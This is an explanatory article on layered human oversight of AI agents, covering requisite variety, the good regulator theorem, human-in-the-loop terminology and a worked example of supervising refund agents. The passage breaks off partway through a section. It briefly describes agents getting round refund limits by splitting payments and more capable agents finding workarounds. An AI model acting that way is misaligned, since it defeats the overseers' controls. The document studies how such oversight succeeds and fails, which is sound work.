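# Hierarchical control structures for human oversight of autonomous AI systems

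## What it means to supervise an AI system in layers

A hierarchical control structure supervises many activities through intermediate layers. In proposals for governing AI, the bottom layer consists of AI agents, which are programs that pursue a task through a series of their own actions, such as sending messages, running code or moving money. Supervisors watch the agents, further supervisors watch those supervisors, and a few people at the top set limits and decide the cases that the lower layers pass up. The supervisors in between may be people or AI systems.

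A few people cannot follow what thousands of agents do, so each layer handles most of what reaches it and passes the rest to the layer above. The idea is older than AI and draws on cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener introduced in 1948. It draws in particular on W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, which concerns how many different responses a regulator needs, and Stafford Beer's viable system model, which repeats one regulatory structure at every level of an organisation. Designers have also borrowed from power station and aircraft engineering, accident analysis, and recent research on AI systems that check other AI systems.

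### From one control loop to a stack of them

In a hypothetical firm, AI agents answer customers and issue refunds. A supervisor, the controller, oversees one of these agents. The supervisor's goal is for the agent to pay no refund without a valid claim. The supervisor's command allows the agent to pay up to $200 and requires it to ask before paying more. The controlled process is the agent's work and the customer accounts it changes. Feedback is the record of payments that returns to the supervisor, who compares it with the goal and then lowers the limit, reverses a payment, suspends the agent or changes nothing.

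Control engineers call such a loop closed. If the supervisor sets the limit but never reads the record, the loop is open, and the limit works only for cases the supervisor foresaw. In an intermediate form, the loop closes only when some event triggers it. For example, if a supervisor checks an agent only after an alarm, the agent runs without correction until an alarm goes off.

*Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems* (Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, 2024) defines control as having enough influence on a situation to move it into, or keep it in, a region the controller prefers. Weaker influence does not count as control. The controller must therefore be able to perceive the situation and act on it, and no other force can have a much stronger effect on it than the controller does. The controller judges outcomes by reference values that other stakeholders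 may not share. Under this definition, a supervisor who can comment on an AI agent's refund but cannot stop it has influence over the agent but does not control it.

The smallest stack of loops has two levels, a person above an automatic controller. Engineers call the person's role supervisory control, a term they associate with Thomas Sheridan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It came out of work on remote manipulators in the 1960s, where, according to a National Academies volume, it offered a way around the time delay between a distant operator and the machine. *Supervisory control of manipulation* (Ferrell and Sheridan, 1967) set out design concepts for it. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) explains the analogy behind the name, in which a boss gives general directives and the staff turn them into detailed actions and send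 back summaries.

In the strict sense of supervision, a person sets the initial conditions for a computer, adjusts it from time to time and receives information from it, while the computer runs its own control loop with the outside world through sensors and effectors. In a looser sense, the computer has no loop of its own and only condenses data for the person or turns the person's commands into detailed actions. Sheridan and Hennessy point out that the supervisor may be unable to tell which is happening, because everything he or she sees comes through the computer. They add that one supervisor may serve many low-level controllers, and that further layers of computation may sit between the person and the task.

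The firm can add another controller above its first one. A division supervisor wants the team supervisors to catch bad refunds without holding up good ones, so it sets limits on what they may approve on their own and receives their summary reports. Each team supervisor now controls the agents and is also part of the process that the division supervisor controls. The added layer also changes the quality of the feedback, because the division supervisor learns about the agents from the team supervisors, whose work it must also judge.

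Sheridan and Hennessy's report of a two-day workshop of nine experts contains two conjectures about the effects of adding levels to a control hierarchy. The first is that the more levels a command passes through, the more likely a wrong command is to lead to a loss of control, unless subordinates interpret it sensibly on the spot. The second is that levels tend to be loosely coupled, so people at one level see little of what happens at the others. This saves effort in normal operation, but makes it very hard for the supervisor to work out the system's state when something goes wrong. The workshop offered no measurements to support either conjecture, but both recur in later work on accidents and organisations.

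### A firm with 1,000 agents

The firm has 1,000 agents in teams of ten. Each team has a supervisor, each of ten division supervisors oversees ten team supervisors, and one human board directs the divisions. The agents run into 4,000 problems an hour. A problem is any event that needs a decision from above the agent, such as a claim outside the agent's limits, a payment that looks wrong, or two agents working against each other on one account. If the problems are spread evenly, the load is as follows.

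| Layer | Number | Directly below each | Problems an hour arising below each | Who can fill the post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board | 1 | 10 division supervisors | 4,000 | People |
| Division supervisors | 10 | 10 team supervisors | 400 | People or AI systems |
| Team supervisors | 100 | 10 agents | 40 | People or AI systems |
| Agents | 1,000 | None | 4 in each agent's own work | AI systems |

Some or all of the 110 supervisors between the agents and the board could be AI systems. If people fill all these posts, the firm needs 11 human supervisors for every 100 agents, and a person in charge of a team has 90 seconds for each problem. With AI systems supervising the teams and people supervising the divisions, each of those ten people would face a problem every nine seconds if the layer below passed everything up, and the board would face more than one a second if the divisions did the same.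 However the firm fills the posts, the board can deal with only a small part of what happens, so the design depends on what the supervisors below it settle and what they choose to report.

### Three meanings of hierarchy

People use the word "hierarchy" for at least three arrangements, and an argument that holds for one can fail for another. The first is a chain of authority, in which one part may command another but not be commanded by it. Sheridan and Hennessy place two subsystems on different levels when control passes in only one direction between them. The second is containment, in which a larger unit consists of smaller ones. The third is a difference in speed, in which slow decisions set the conditions for fast ones.

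The P2P Foundation's *Hierarchy Theory* reproduces a summary of the field by the botanist Timothy Allen, who lists five criteria that can place one level above another. The upper level may be the context of the lower, constrain it, behave more slowly, have parts that hold together more strongly, or contain it. These criteria often coincide, but sometimes only some apply. In Allen's example, an army contains its soldiers because it consists of them, whereas the general at the top of the command does not consist of soldiers.

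A pecking order among hens is a purer case of rank, because the top hen outranks the others but does not contain them and lives at the same pace as they do. Constraint can also exist without anyone in command. According to Allen, mammals have five digits because their heritage allows no other number, although other numbers are physically possible.

The invented firm has all three kinds of hierarchy, but in different places. Authority runs between posts, from the board to the division supervisors and on down. Containment holds between units, such as a division and its ten teams, rather than between their supervisors. Tempo usually follows rank, since the board might revise its limits every few months while an agent acts every few seconds. This changes in an emergency. If the board orders a division to halt, it has to act as fast as the agents do, and a design that works because the board needs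 to make only slow decisions doesn't ensure that it can make a quick one.

### In the loop, on the loop, in command

The usual terms for the human's role come from a different tradition, and their history is muddled. Anderson and Fort (2022), in *Human Where?*, traced "human in the loop" to control engineering of the 1950s, much of it for weapons, and found the first clear printed use in a 1958 report from the United States Naval Research Laboratory. Engineers of that period regarded the human as a component whose variability was a nuisance. Two of them wrote in 1954 that the operator's task should ideally be "no more complex than that of a simple amplifier". Later writers used "human in the loop" for people who monitor a system, people who train an algorithm and people with any involvement at all.

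In AI policy, the terms are now used more narrowly. The European Commission's 2019 *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* name three approaches to oversight: human in the loop, human on the loop and human in command. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026), a paper on robots and AI in critical infrastructure, gives definitions precise enough to apply to the firm.

With a human in the loop, the system cannot take an action until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can interrupt it, override it or take back control. A human in command works at the strategic level, setting the goals, the safety limits and the thresholds for escalation (passing a case to a higher layer when the lower one lacks the ability or authority to settle it). Sharma and Pursiainen regard the line between approval and override as the decisive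 one. It determines whether the system waits or carries on when the person does nothing. They also describe a fourth mode, human out of the loop, for tasks such as balancing the load on a power grid within milliseconds, where people are too slow to take part.

The older definitions from the Commission's expert group differ in places. As Anderson and Fort report them, a human in the loop is *capable* of intervening in every decision cycle, which is weaker than being required to approve each action. A reader told that a system has a human in the loop therefore still has to check whether the system waits for that human's approval.

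Layered designs combine these modes of oversight. In the firm, a team leader might have to approve refunds above $200 and only monitor the rest, while the board is in command and sees almost no individual refunds. Putting the board in the loop for every problem would require those 4,000 approvals an hour. Even at a manageable rate, approval can be a formality. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) describes systems in which a person's job is to approve decisions the computer has already made, and which were not designed to respect that person's judgement.

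### Oversight and control

Manheim and Homewood are mainly concerned with another pair of terms, "control" and "oversight", which regulators and researchers often use interchangeably. They reserve "control" for operational measures taken before or during a system's operation to prevent failures. They use "oversight" for measures taken afterwards, or at the level of policy and governance, to detect failures, repair them or create incentives to avoid future ones. Their term "supervision" covers both. They argue that oversight meant to prevent failures needs some form of control.

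A team supervisor who blocks a suspicious refund before the money leaves exercises control. A division supervisor who reads last week's refunds and rewrites the procedure exercises oversight, as does the board when it sets policy. Cybernetic terminology does not distinguish the two. In cybernetic terms, a board that reads a quarterly report and changes the limits has closed a control loop, though a very slow one, and it can control a given harm only if the harm takes longer than a quarter to develop.

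The boundary between oversight and control also depends on how one defines the system. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with human quality inspectors at the end. The inspectors provide oversight if the line is treated as a separate system, but they are part of its control if the line and inspectors are treated as one system. The definition by timing also does not always hold within their own scheme, because their table of oversight mechanisms includes tiered escalation, which layered designs rely on, and places it during operation. According to the table, tiered escalation needs continuous monitoring and a clear definition of failure, and it fails because of institutional inertia, slow response, or an inability to recognise or correct failures.

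The distinction between oversight and control is still worth keeping because proposals for layered oversight commonly promise both under one name. A structure can be good at finding out what went wrong but poor at stopping it. Manheim and Homewood doubt that either oversight or control will suffice for many future autonomous systems, and they ask anyone who deploys one to argue that its supervision is adequate for the particular risk, which takes more than pointing to a human somewhere in the structure.

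### What a layered structure takes for granted

For the firm's board to be in charge of 1,000 agents in more than name, six things have to be true.

1. Overseers can respond to enough of the cases. A team supervisor needs time for 40 problems an hour, and also a suitable response to each kind of problem that turns up.
2. Overseers know what they oversee. Sheridan and Hennessy held that the supervisor of a complex, partly automatic system cannot be aware of everything in it at once, so the knowledge has to be selective and the selection has to be right. Manheim and Homewood call the ability to detect failures indispensable to every form of oversight.
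3. Overseers can treat units separately. If agents in different teams work on the same accounts or run on the same AI model, a fault may appear in many teams together, and a correction in one team may cause trouble in another.
4. Reports are true and arrive in time. By the time an agent's action reaches the board, two layers have summarised it.
5. The middle layers deserve the trust that the layers above give them. According to Sheridan and Hennessy, an operator's behaviour depends on how trustworthy a system seems, whatever its real reliability. They cite a finding of 1982 that fairly inexperienced operators may hand a task to a computer even when available evidence shows that they could do it better and faster themselves.
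6. The top can act. The board needs the authority, the time and the technical means to change or stop what happens below, which the European Union's rule on human oversight of high-risk AI also presupposes. If the board hears of a run of wrong refunds only after the money has gone, it can change the limits for the next run and do nothing about this one.

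## Requisite variety and the limits of an overseer

A team supervisor who has time for every problem may still have too few ways to respond. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) proved a lower limit on the number of different responses a regulator needs, which he called the law of requisite variety. Variety is the number of distinguishable states or actions of a system. It is often measured in bits, as a base-2 logarithm, so eight possibilities are three bits.

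Ashby describes the problem as a game. One player picks a disturbance, the other sees it and picks a response, and a table gives the outcome for each pair. In his first table, the second player can always force the same outcome by answering each disturbance differently. The law describes what happens when that player has too few responses. Control succeeds when certain quantities, called the essential variables, stay within limits. Body temperature is an essential variable for an animal, and in the firm one might be the error in what a customer has received.

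### Twelve overpayments and four corrections

Suppose an agent sometimes overpays a customer by a multiple of $10, up to $120, which gives 12 possible disturbances. The team supervisor has four responses, which take back $20, $50, $80 or $110. The table shows the error that remains after each response, with a minus sign where the customer ends up short and the best response for each overpayment in bold.

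| Overpayment | Take back $20 | Take back $50 | Take back $80 | Take back $110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | **−10** | −40 | −70 | −100 |
| $20 | **0** | −30 | −60 | −90 |
| $30 | **10** | −20 | −50 | −80 |
| $40 | 20 | **−10** | −40 | −70 |
| $50 | 30 | **0** | −30 | −60 |
| $60 | 40 | **10** | −20 | −50 |
| $70 | 50 | 20 | **−10** | −40 |
| $80 | 60 | 30 | **0** | −30 |
| $90 | 70 | 40 | **10** | −20 |
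| $100 | 80 | 50 | 20 | **−10** |
| $110 | 90 | 60 | 30 | **0** |
| $120 | 100 | 70 | 40 | **10** |

Three different errors remain, which is the fewest possible. All the entries in a column differ, so a given error appears at most once per column and at most four times in the table. Twelve disturbances must therefore produce at least 12/4 = 3 different errors. The supervisor succeeds if the firm accepts errors of up to $10 either way, but needs 12 corrections if the firm requires the same error every time.

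Ashby also states the law in terms of entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits and takes account of how likely each possibility is. Write D for the disturbance, R for the response and E for the outcome. When each response turns different disturbances into different outcomes, anyone who knows the response can work back from the outcome to the disturbance. For that person the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance, and for someone who does not know the response it cannot be less uncertain. This gives

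H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R given D) − H(R).

The middle term is the uncertainty about the response for someone who already knows the disturbance. It is zero if the disturbance fixes the response, and the formula then takes its familiar form:

H(E) ≥ H(D) − H(R).

If all 12 overpayments are equally likely, H(D) is about 3.58 bits. For the supervisor in the table, the four corrections have an entropy of 2 bits and the three remaining errors have an entropy of about 1.58 bits, which is the minimum possible under the law. If a supervisor picked corrections at random, the response entropy would also be 2 bits, but the middle term would be 2 bits as well and cancel it, so the outcome would be at least as uncertain as if nobody had intervened.

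The useful quantity is therefore the mutual information H(R) − H(R given D), which is the information that the responses carry about the disturbances. Ashby observed that a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication.

In *The Law of Requisite Knowledge*, Heylighen and Joslyn (1993) treat a regulator's need to know which response fits as a separate law, related to the good regulator theorem, which concerns whether a regulator must be a model of what it regulates. They point out that this need is in tension with the need for a variety of responses, because having more responses makes it harder to choose the right one.

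### One response for every case

A fifth command could let the supervisor hold a payment before the money leaves. The outcome would then be that the agent pays nothing, whatever the overpayment would have been. If the supervisor has only this command, the response and the outcome both have zero entropy, whereas the familiar formula would put the outcome's entropy at 3.58 bits or more. The formula fails here because the new column contains the same entry 12 times, so nobody can tell from an unpaid refund which error the agent was about to make.

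The counting argument extends to such cases. If one response can turn up to *k* different disturbances into the same outcome, four responses leave at least 12/(4*k*) outcomes, and the limit in bits falls by log₂ *k*. For the hold command, this reduction is the whole 3.58 bits. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a page on the Principia Cybernetica website, includes a similar term in its version, V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K, where K is the constant reduction from buffering, which absorbs disturbances before the regulator acts.

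Modern restatements often leave the condition out. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) states that complete control requires the regulator's variety to be at least as great as the environment's. Taken literally, this would rule out the hold command. *The Status of Requisite Variety* (Dewhurst, 1991) calls Ashby's law "a limited tautology" and warns that people who treat it as an empirical truth may miss options when designing a controller. The inequality follows necessarily from its conditions, but whether a particular firm or machine meets them is a question of fact.

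A supervisor who holds every payment stops the sound ones as well as the wrong ones, so in practice the supervisor has to choose whether to hold each payment or let it through. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 payments are wrong, and that the supervisor's check catches nine of them but also flags 5 per cent of the 990 sound ones. The supervisor then holds nine wrong payments and about 50 sound ones. Extra commands would not help this supervisor, who needs better evidence about each payment.

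The halt command also has a single outcome only while the agent can still stop safely. Once the money has gone, a halt leaves the firm with 12 different losses. An agent halted midway through a transfer may have debited one account without crediting the other.

### The argument that people must lose control

Some writers on AI safety use requisite variety to argue that people cannot keep control of AI systems whose variety exceeds their own.

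1. Overseers keep outcomes acceptable only if they have a suitable response to each situation that needs a different one.
2. As AI systems grow in number and complexity, they produce more of these situations every hour.
3. People can think through only a roughly fixed number of situations an hour.
4. Beyond some point, therefore, people cannot respond to enough of the situations, and they lose control.

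The conclusion is meant to hold even if the AI systems report truthfully, recognise every problem and want people to decide. Its proponents accept that it could fail in some cases. People might find a way to think faster, or the number of important decisions might stay level while the systems grow. People might also need to convey only a finite amount about what they want, after which the systems would need no more guidance.

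A stronger version of the argument concerns the world in which the systems act. To control an effect, a controller needs a closed loop and a model of where the effect leads. AI systems that maintained and reproduced themselves would affect their surroundings through more physical interactions than any controller could track, so defenders of this version conclude that no method could guarantee long-term safety. They accept that all control is incomplete but ask whether the control that is possible exceeds the control that is necessary, which depends on which variety matters.

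An agent can word a refund letter in many ways without creating a new situation for its supervisor each time. The supervisor needs only enough responses to have an acceptable one for every situation, and that number depends on how much error the firm will accept. If the firm accepts errors of up to $10 either way, the supervisor needs all four corrections. If it accepts errors of $40, the corrections of $50 and $80 are enough, and if it accepts $70, the $50 correction is enough for every case. In the stronger version of the argument, the essential variable is human survival over centuries. Nobody has a list of the disturbances that threaten it or of the responses that would meet them, so the law can't be used to show whether an overseer has enough responses.

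The growth in variety also looks less daunting in bits, the units that the law adds and subtracts, than in states. A thousand agents with 12 possible faults each have 12¹⁰⁰⁰ joint states, but in bits they have only 1,000 times the variety of one agent, provided that their faults are independent. Likewise, 100 team supervisors have 100 times the variety of one. A structure can keep pace by adding supervisors as it adds agents, which is not possible with a single board.

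Even the board has enough commands to choose from. Overseers respond repeatedly, and two commands over ten moves already make 1,024 possible sequences. The firm's 4,000 problems an hour, at 3.58 bits each, come to about 4 bits a second, and a person could match that rate by pressing one of 12 buttons slightly more than once a second. But the presses would carry no information about the problems unless the person had understood each one. The premise that human capacity is fixed is right about understanding, and the argument is strongest there.

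### Reducing what reaches people and extending what they do

Stafford Beer, whose viable system model builds on Ashby's law, treated the law as a design problem. Managers can reduce the variety that reaches them, which he called attenuation, or increase the effect and reach of their responses, which he called amplification.

The firm can attenuate variety in advance by restricting what agents can do. If agents cannot pay refunds above $30, no overpayment can exceed $30, and only the first three rows of the table remain. A single standing correction of $20 then leaves the same three errors that previously required four corrections. But a customer with a larger valid claim has to wait for a person, and the firm loses some of the benefit of having agents.

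Restrictions of this kind weaken the premise that variety must keep growing, because people decide which tools and permissions an agent gains. But they work only if the agent cannot get around them. If an agent can split one refund into five, a limit on the size of each refund does not prevent larger overpayments. A more capable agent may also find workarounds that its designers did not list.

A report that leaves out most cases is also a form of attenuation, but it reduces only what the overseer sees. The overpayments still reach customers' accounts. If the team supervisor summarises 40 problems an hour in one line, the division supervisor has less to read, but someone or something must still deal with all 40.

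A written rule is the simplest amplifier. For example, one person decides that the firm will not refund gift cards, and software applies that decision to 1,000 agents. More complex tools classify problems, propose answers or settle routine cases on their own. Whether their variety counts as the overseer's depends on who sets their goals.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They separate the entity that sets the goals from the system it uses to achieve them, and only the system needs requisite variety. On this view, people can remain in control without personally matching the variety of AI agents, provided they can set and change the goals and the goals of the system's parts are sufficiently aligned with theirs. Software that settles refunds by criteria nobody at the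 firm can inspect or alter adds variety to a regulator, but people no longer direct it. If the tools are themselves AI systems, the firm has to oversee them too.

Chin and colleagues include in requisite variety a system's power to intervene, how often it can intervene, and whether its decision-making will use all the power it has. A system can also lack variety because its reaction time or reach is insufficient. The responses an overseer nominally has can be called its intrinsic variety, and those it can and will use in a given case can be called its effective variety.

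A team supervisor may have 12 commands, an intrinsic variety of 3.58 bits, and 90 seconds for each problem. If a supervisor short of time approves 95 per cent of cases and rejects the rest without regard to their content, only two of the commands are used. The choice between them does not depend on the disturbance, so the effective variety, measured as mutual information, is zero.

Effective variety can also exceed the number of tools. Wang and colleagues, who write about designing agents rather than overseers, observe that a small set of tools may do more than a large one if the agent can combine them flexibly. They also infer from Ashby's law that an agent with very many options must use some of its capacity to choose among them. They propose a hierarchical organisation in which the agent works with the options relevant to the task and draws on the full range only when these are insufficient.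 The same reasoning supports having team supervisors settle refunds with a few commands and pass unusual cases to a higher level.

The argument from variety therefore holds for an overseer who has to understand every case separately, cannot restrict or halt the agents without unacceptable losses, and has no tools that reliably serve human goals. Greater AI capability could make each of these conditions more likely, for instance by making limits easier to evade, but the law of requisite variety does not imply that it will.

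### The CASE inequalities

In *The CASE Framework* (2026), Telukunta, Lilis and Baron try to turn requisite variety into a test that a company can apply before it deploys agents. Their preprint, dated August 2026, draws on their experience of running agent platforms in large companies. The framework assigns control theory to the single agent, complex systems theory to groups of agents, cybernetics to people supervising agents, and engineering operations to the whole fleet. For people supervising agents, the first condition is

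H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A given O).

H(A) is the entropy of the agent behaviour that needs regulating, and H(O) is the variety of the oversight system. The right-hand side is the mutual information between the two, which can never exceed the entropy of either, so every possible overseer satisfies the inequality. An overseer who does nothing has zero entropy and shares no information with the agents, which gives 0 ≥ 0. One who decides each refund by flipping a coin also satisfies it, with 1 ≥ 0. As written, the condition rules out no overseer, so it cannot support the paper's claim that unaided human oversight fails "mathematically, not managerially".

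A meaningful condition has to include a limit on outcomes. If the firm can tolerate an outcome entropy of at most *h*, and Ashby's condition on the columns holds, his formula requires the mutual information to be at least H(A) − *h*. With 12 equally likely overpayments and three tolerated errors, an overseer must have at least 2 bits of information about each overpayment, so the coin-flipper, who has none, fails.

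Telukunta and colleagues then give a second condition, which they want companies to treat as a bar to deployment if it is not met at the busiest moment:

V(human) × G ≥ V(agents).

G is the gain from engineering, which includes automated triage, summaries, tiered escalation, showing people only the exceptions, and AI assistance. Unlike the first condition, this one can fail, which is an advantage, but the gain it requires depends on whether variety is measured as a count or in bits. If variety is a count, a supervisor with four responses who faces 12 disturbances needs a gain of 3. If variety is in bits, as the first inequality implies, 2 × G must reach 3.58, so the required gain is 1.79. For one such supervisor facing 1,000 independent agents, the required gain is about 1,800 in bits and has more than 1,000 digits as a count.

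The gain G also combines attenuation with amplification. Software that hides 99 of every 100 problems from a supervisor reduces the workload a hundredfold, even if it hides the ones the supervisor needed to see. Telukunta and colleagues concede that the entropy of agent behaviour is hard to estimate in production, and they give no method for measuring G. A company that calculates the gain it needs from V(agents)/V(human) and then declares that its tools supply it has not tested whether they do.

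A company could measure the gain by results. Suppose a team supervisor working alone correctly settles 20 of the 40 problems that arise each hour. The company adds software that settles 30 by rule and passes on ten, which leaves the supervisor six minutes for each. By workload, the gain is four. To check this, the company would plant faults with known right answers during the busiest hour and follow each one to its outcome, including those the software never showed to anyone. If the software got six of its 30 wrong and the supervisor got all ten right, together they would settle 34 correctly. The gain would be 1.7, short of the 2 needed to settle all 40 correctly. Such a test covers only the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant.

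CASE's list of mechanisms includes some of what this would take, namely deliberate fault injection and timed drills of the override, but its maturity score mainly counts mechanisms. A company earns 0.25 out of 1 for a layer by documenting a quarter of that layer's mechanism types on at least some agents. Only the highest of the five scoring bands requires the company to measure how effective the mechanisms are.

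The paper's evidence from real failures does not fill the gap. Telukunta and colleagues collected 62 incidents. They classified two as primarily failures of human supervision and counted such failures as at least a contributing factor in 69 per cent. Language models coded the incidents, and the first author settled disagreements. Two models from different providers agreed reasonably well on the main classification, scoring 0.643, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. But their lists of contributing factors overlapped by an average of only 0.173 out of 1, and the 69 per cent depends heavily on such lists. The category also includes people who lacked an adequate model or the authority to act, so it does not isolate a shortage of variety.

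In a third inequality, the required gain rises with the number of agents. When a company automates deployment so fully that releasing new agents takes no human work, their number can grow faster than the capacity to oversee them. Telukunta and colleagues call this the zero-touch deployment paradox. They report that oversight became the limit on growth on their own platforms once automation removed the delay in releasing agents, but they give no figures. The practical advice is still sound despite the problems with the formulas. A firm that plans to double its 1,000 agents should work out beforehand who or what will handle another 4,000 problems an hour.

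### Auditing agents that keep choosing new paths

One thorough inspection can provide much of the oversight that conventional automation needs, because a program that follows a fixed sequence of steps does only what its designers could have listed. An agent chooses its steps as it runs, partly in response to what it reads. In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, Janssen (2026) argues from requisite variety that a one-off audit is the wrong kind of mechanism to be the only oversight of such agents, because they continue to produce new behaviour after the audit.

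If the firm's auditor finishes an audit on 1 January, the agents will run into about 35 million problems over the following year, at 4,000 an hour, day and night. The auditor's response cannot depend on any of these problems, except to the extent that last year's faults predict this year's. If they predict nothing, H(R given D) equals H(R) in the longer form of Ashby's formula, so the two terms cancel and the outcomes are at least as uncertain as the disturbances.

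An audit can still change which disturbances occur. An auditor who gets the refund limit cut to $30 prevents larger overpayments for the whole year, and one who insists on a working hold command gives the supervisors a response that fits every case. The argument is therefore strongest against an audit that ends in a certificate and leaves the agents unchanged. Janssen calls the argument an application of the law of requisite variety, not an information-theoretic proof, and grades it in his register of claims as a defensible but contestable inference.

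Replacing the audit with a continuous log does not by itself close the control loop. According to Janssen, a legal condition becomes an essential variable only when somebody can measure it, sense it through some channel, apply a decision rule to it and intervene. One of his examples is whether a person was able to step in. A log that records each refund as sent and permitted does not show whether any supervisor had the authority and time to hold the payment.

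## Whether an overseer needs a model of what it oversees

Designers of layered oversight often require an overseer to have a model of what it oversees, in addition to requisite variety. They usually cite a theorem that Roger Conant and Ashby published in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Regulatory Models* gives the common reading, that a successful regulator must be or have a homomorphic representation of the system, meaning a simplified copy that preserves its structure. Telukunta and colleagues conclude from the theorem that people who supervise AI agents should work from structured models of behaviour instead of raw records. Such a model would include what the agent intends, the range it may act in and a score for how far it has strayed.

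The theorem proves much less than its common reading, which implies that a supervisor cannot control an agent well without understanding it.

### What Conant and Ashby proved

A system is in one of several states, each with a fixed probability. A regulator responds, and the state and response together determine the outcome. Conant and Ashby count regulation as successful when the entropy of the outcome is as low as the situation allows. By this criterion, regulation can succeed even if nobody wants the outcome. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (Harwood, 2024) repeats the example of a thermostat that counts as a good regulator because it almost always brings a room to 350°F.

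The proof starts with a regulator that, in one state, sometimes picks a response that leads to outcome A and sometimes one that leads to outcome B. If it instead always picked the response that leads to whichever outcome is more likely overall, the two probabilities would become more unequal, which always lowers entropy. The original regulator was therefore not optimal, and an optimal regulator produces only one outcome in each state. It may still choose at random among responses that lead to that outcome, but this randomness does not lower entropy further. Without it, the response is a deterministic function of the state, which Conant and Ashby call a model.

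Despite the word "every" in its title, Conant and Ashby's "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System" proves its theorem only for the simplest optimal regulators. Conant and Ashby concede that an optimal regulator with needless randomness is not a model in the theorem's sense. The proof also assumes that the regulator already knows the system's state, since it lets the regulator respond directly to that state.

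### An overseer that learns nothing

Suppose an alarm has alerted a team supervisor that an agent is sending refunds to the wrong accounts. Either the agent has misread an instruction or an outsider has taken control of it, and the two are equally likely. The supervisor can halt the agent or let it run.

| State | Halt the agent | Let it run |
|---|---|---|
| Agent misread an instruction | No more money leaves | Firm pays the wrong customers |
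| Outsider controls the agent | No more money leaves | Firm pays a thief |

A supervisor who halts in the first case and tosses a coin in the second stops the money 75 per cent of the time, and the outcome has an entropy of about 0.81 bits. Only a supervisor who always halts brings the entropy to zero, so the best regulator is a constant. To follow this policy, the supervisor has to know that something is wrong, but not what. The policy still satisfies the theorem, because a constant is a function of the state, even though the response carries no information about which state the agent is in.

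Richens, Abel and colleagues make the same objection in *General agents contain world models* (2025) and do not accept a deterministic policy as meaningful evidence of a model. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) adds that the theorem depends on premises that are very unlikely to hold in real settings.

The model in Conant and Ashby's construction is still a useful idea despite these criticisms. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), which applies Ashby's requirements to language models that judge other systems' work, describes it as a partition that separates any two situations requiring different responses. In the table, both states require a halt, so the partition has a single cell. If the supervisor could also reset stolen passwords, and doing so was worthwhile only after a break-in, the partition would need two cells.

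Conant and Ashby's paper also draws a distinction that matters for oversight whether or not one accepts the theorem. An error-controlled regulator reacts to a deviation after it has begun, whereas a cause-controlled one reacts to the cause before the deviation occurs. Their example of cause control is a cow in an icy wind, whose nervous system senses the cold at the skin and acts before the blood cools. Error control always leaves some variation in the outcome, while cause control can in principle remove all of it. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* classes a judge that sees only a system's output as error-controlled. In the firm, this would describe a supervisor who reads completed payments. A supervisor who sees a proposed payment before the money leaves can still prevent the loss, even without knowing why the agent proposed it.

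As Janssen points out, the theorem applies to a supervisory system that senses, decides and can affect future states, so it doesn't apply to someone who only evaluates past conduct.

### When a regulator has to keep a model

John Wentworth tried to repair the theorem in an Alignment Forum post, *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021). He first drops the assumption that the regulator knows the state, and changes its goal from low entropy to high expected utility, so that it matters which outcome occurs. The regulator receives data, and Bayes' rule gives the probability of each possible state given that data. If two sets of data give the same probabilities, the same response is best for both. The simplest optimal regulator therefore responds as if it had calculated the probabilities and used only those to choose its response. It need not calculate them, since a lookup table with the right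 entries would do equally well.

To show that a regulator must hold a model internally, Wentworth adds a memory and a task that arrives later. The regulator sees the data, stores something about them and only then learns which decision it has to make. His result needs four conditions:

- The regulator makes optimal decisions.
- Information arrives in at least two parts, and the regulator must carry the earlier part forward until it decides.
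- Storing information is costly, so the regulator keeps as little as it can without deciding worse.
- The possible later tasks are varied enough that, whenever two sets of data imply different probabilities, at least one task has a different best response.

Under these conditions, the memory must be equivalent to the full set of probabilities. A memory that gave the same record to two sets of data with different probabilities would lose information needed for some later task, and one that kept separate records for data with the same probabilities would store more than it needed.

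Suppose the team supervisor has halted the agent and will decide in the afternoon whether to reset its passwords. A reset prevents a loss of $1,000 if an outsider was in control. If everyone knows that the reset costs $300, it is worthwhile when the chance of a break-in is above 30 per cent, so the supervisor only has to remember whether the morning's evidence put the chance above that. If the cost could turn out to be anything up to $1,000, the supervisor has to remember the probability itself. For example, a $150 reset is worthwhile at a 20 per cent chance but not at 10 per cent, while a $300 reset is worthwhile at neither.

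The repaired theorem therefore gives a reason to want more understanding from supervisors who face varied and unforeseen decisions, but much less reason to want it from those who apply one rule. Real supervisors are not optimal, so the theorem does not show that they have such models. The need to compress also weakens if the firm can store every record cheaply and consult it later, although someone must then interpret the records when the decision comes. The model covers whichever facts affect the later decisions, so it includes an AI system's inner workings only if some decision depends on them.

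### World models in capable agents

Richens and colleagues instead infer an agent's knowledge from its competence. Their theorem concerns an agent that can pursue many goals, each a sequence of up to *n* steps to achieve in order, or a choice between such sequences. It assumes that, for every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. It also assumes that the environment has finitely many states, all reachable from one another, with fixed probabilities of moving between them, and that the agent sees the state fully and never acts at random.

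An investigator who may set the agent goals can then recover those probabilities from its choices. Each query offers the agent two incompatible goals, and its first action reveals which of them it treats as more achievable. For a true probability *P*, the error of the estimate is at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

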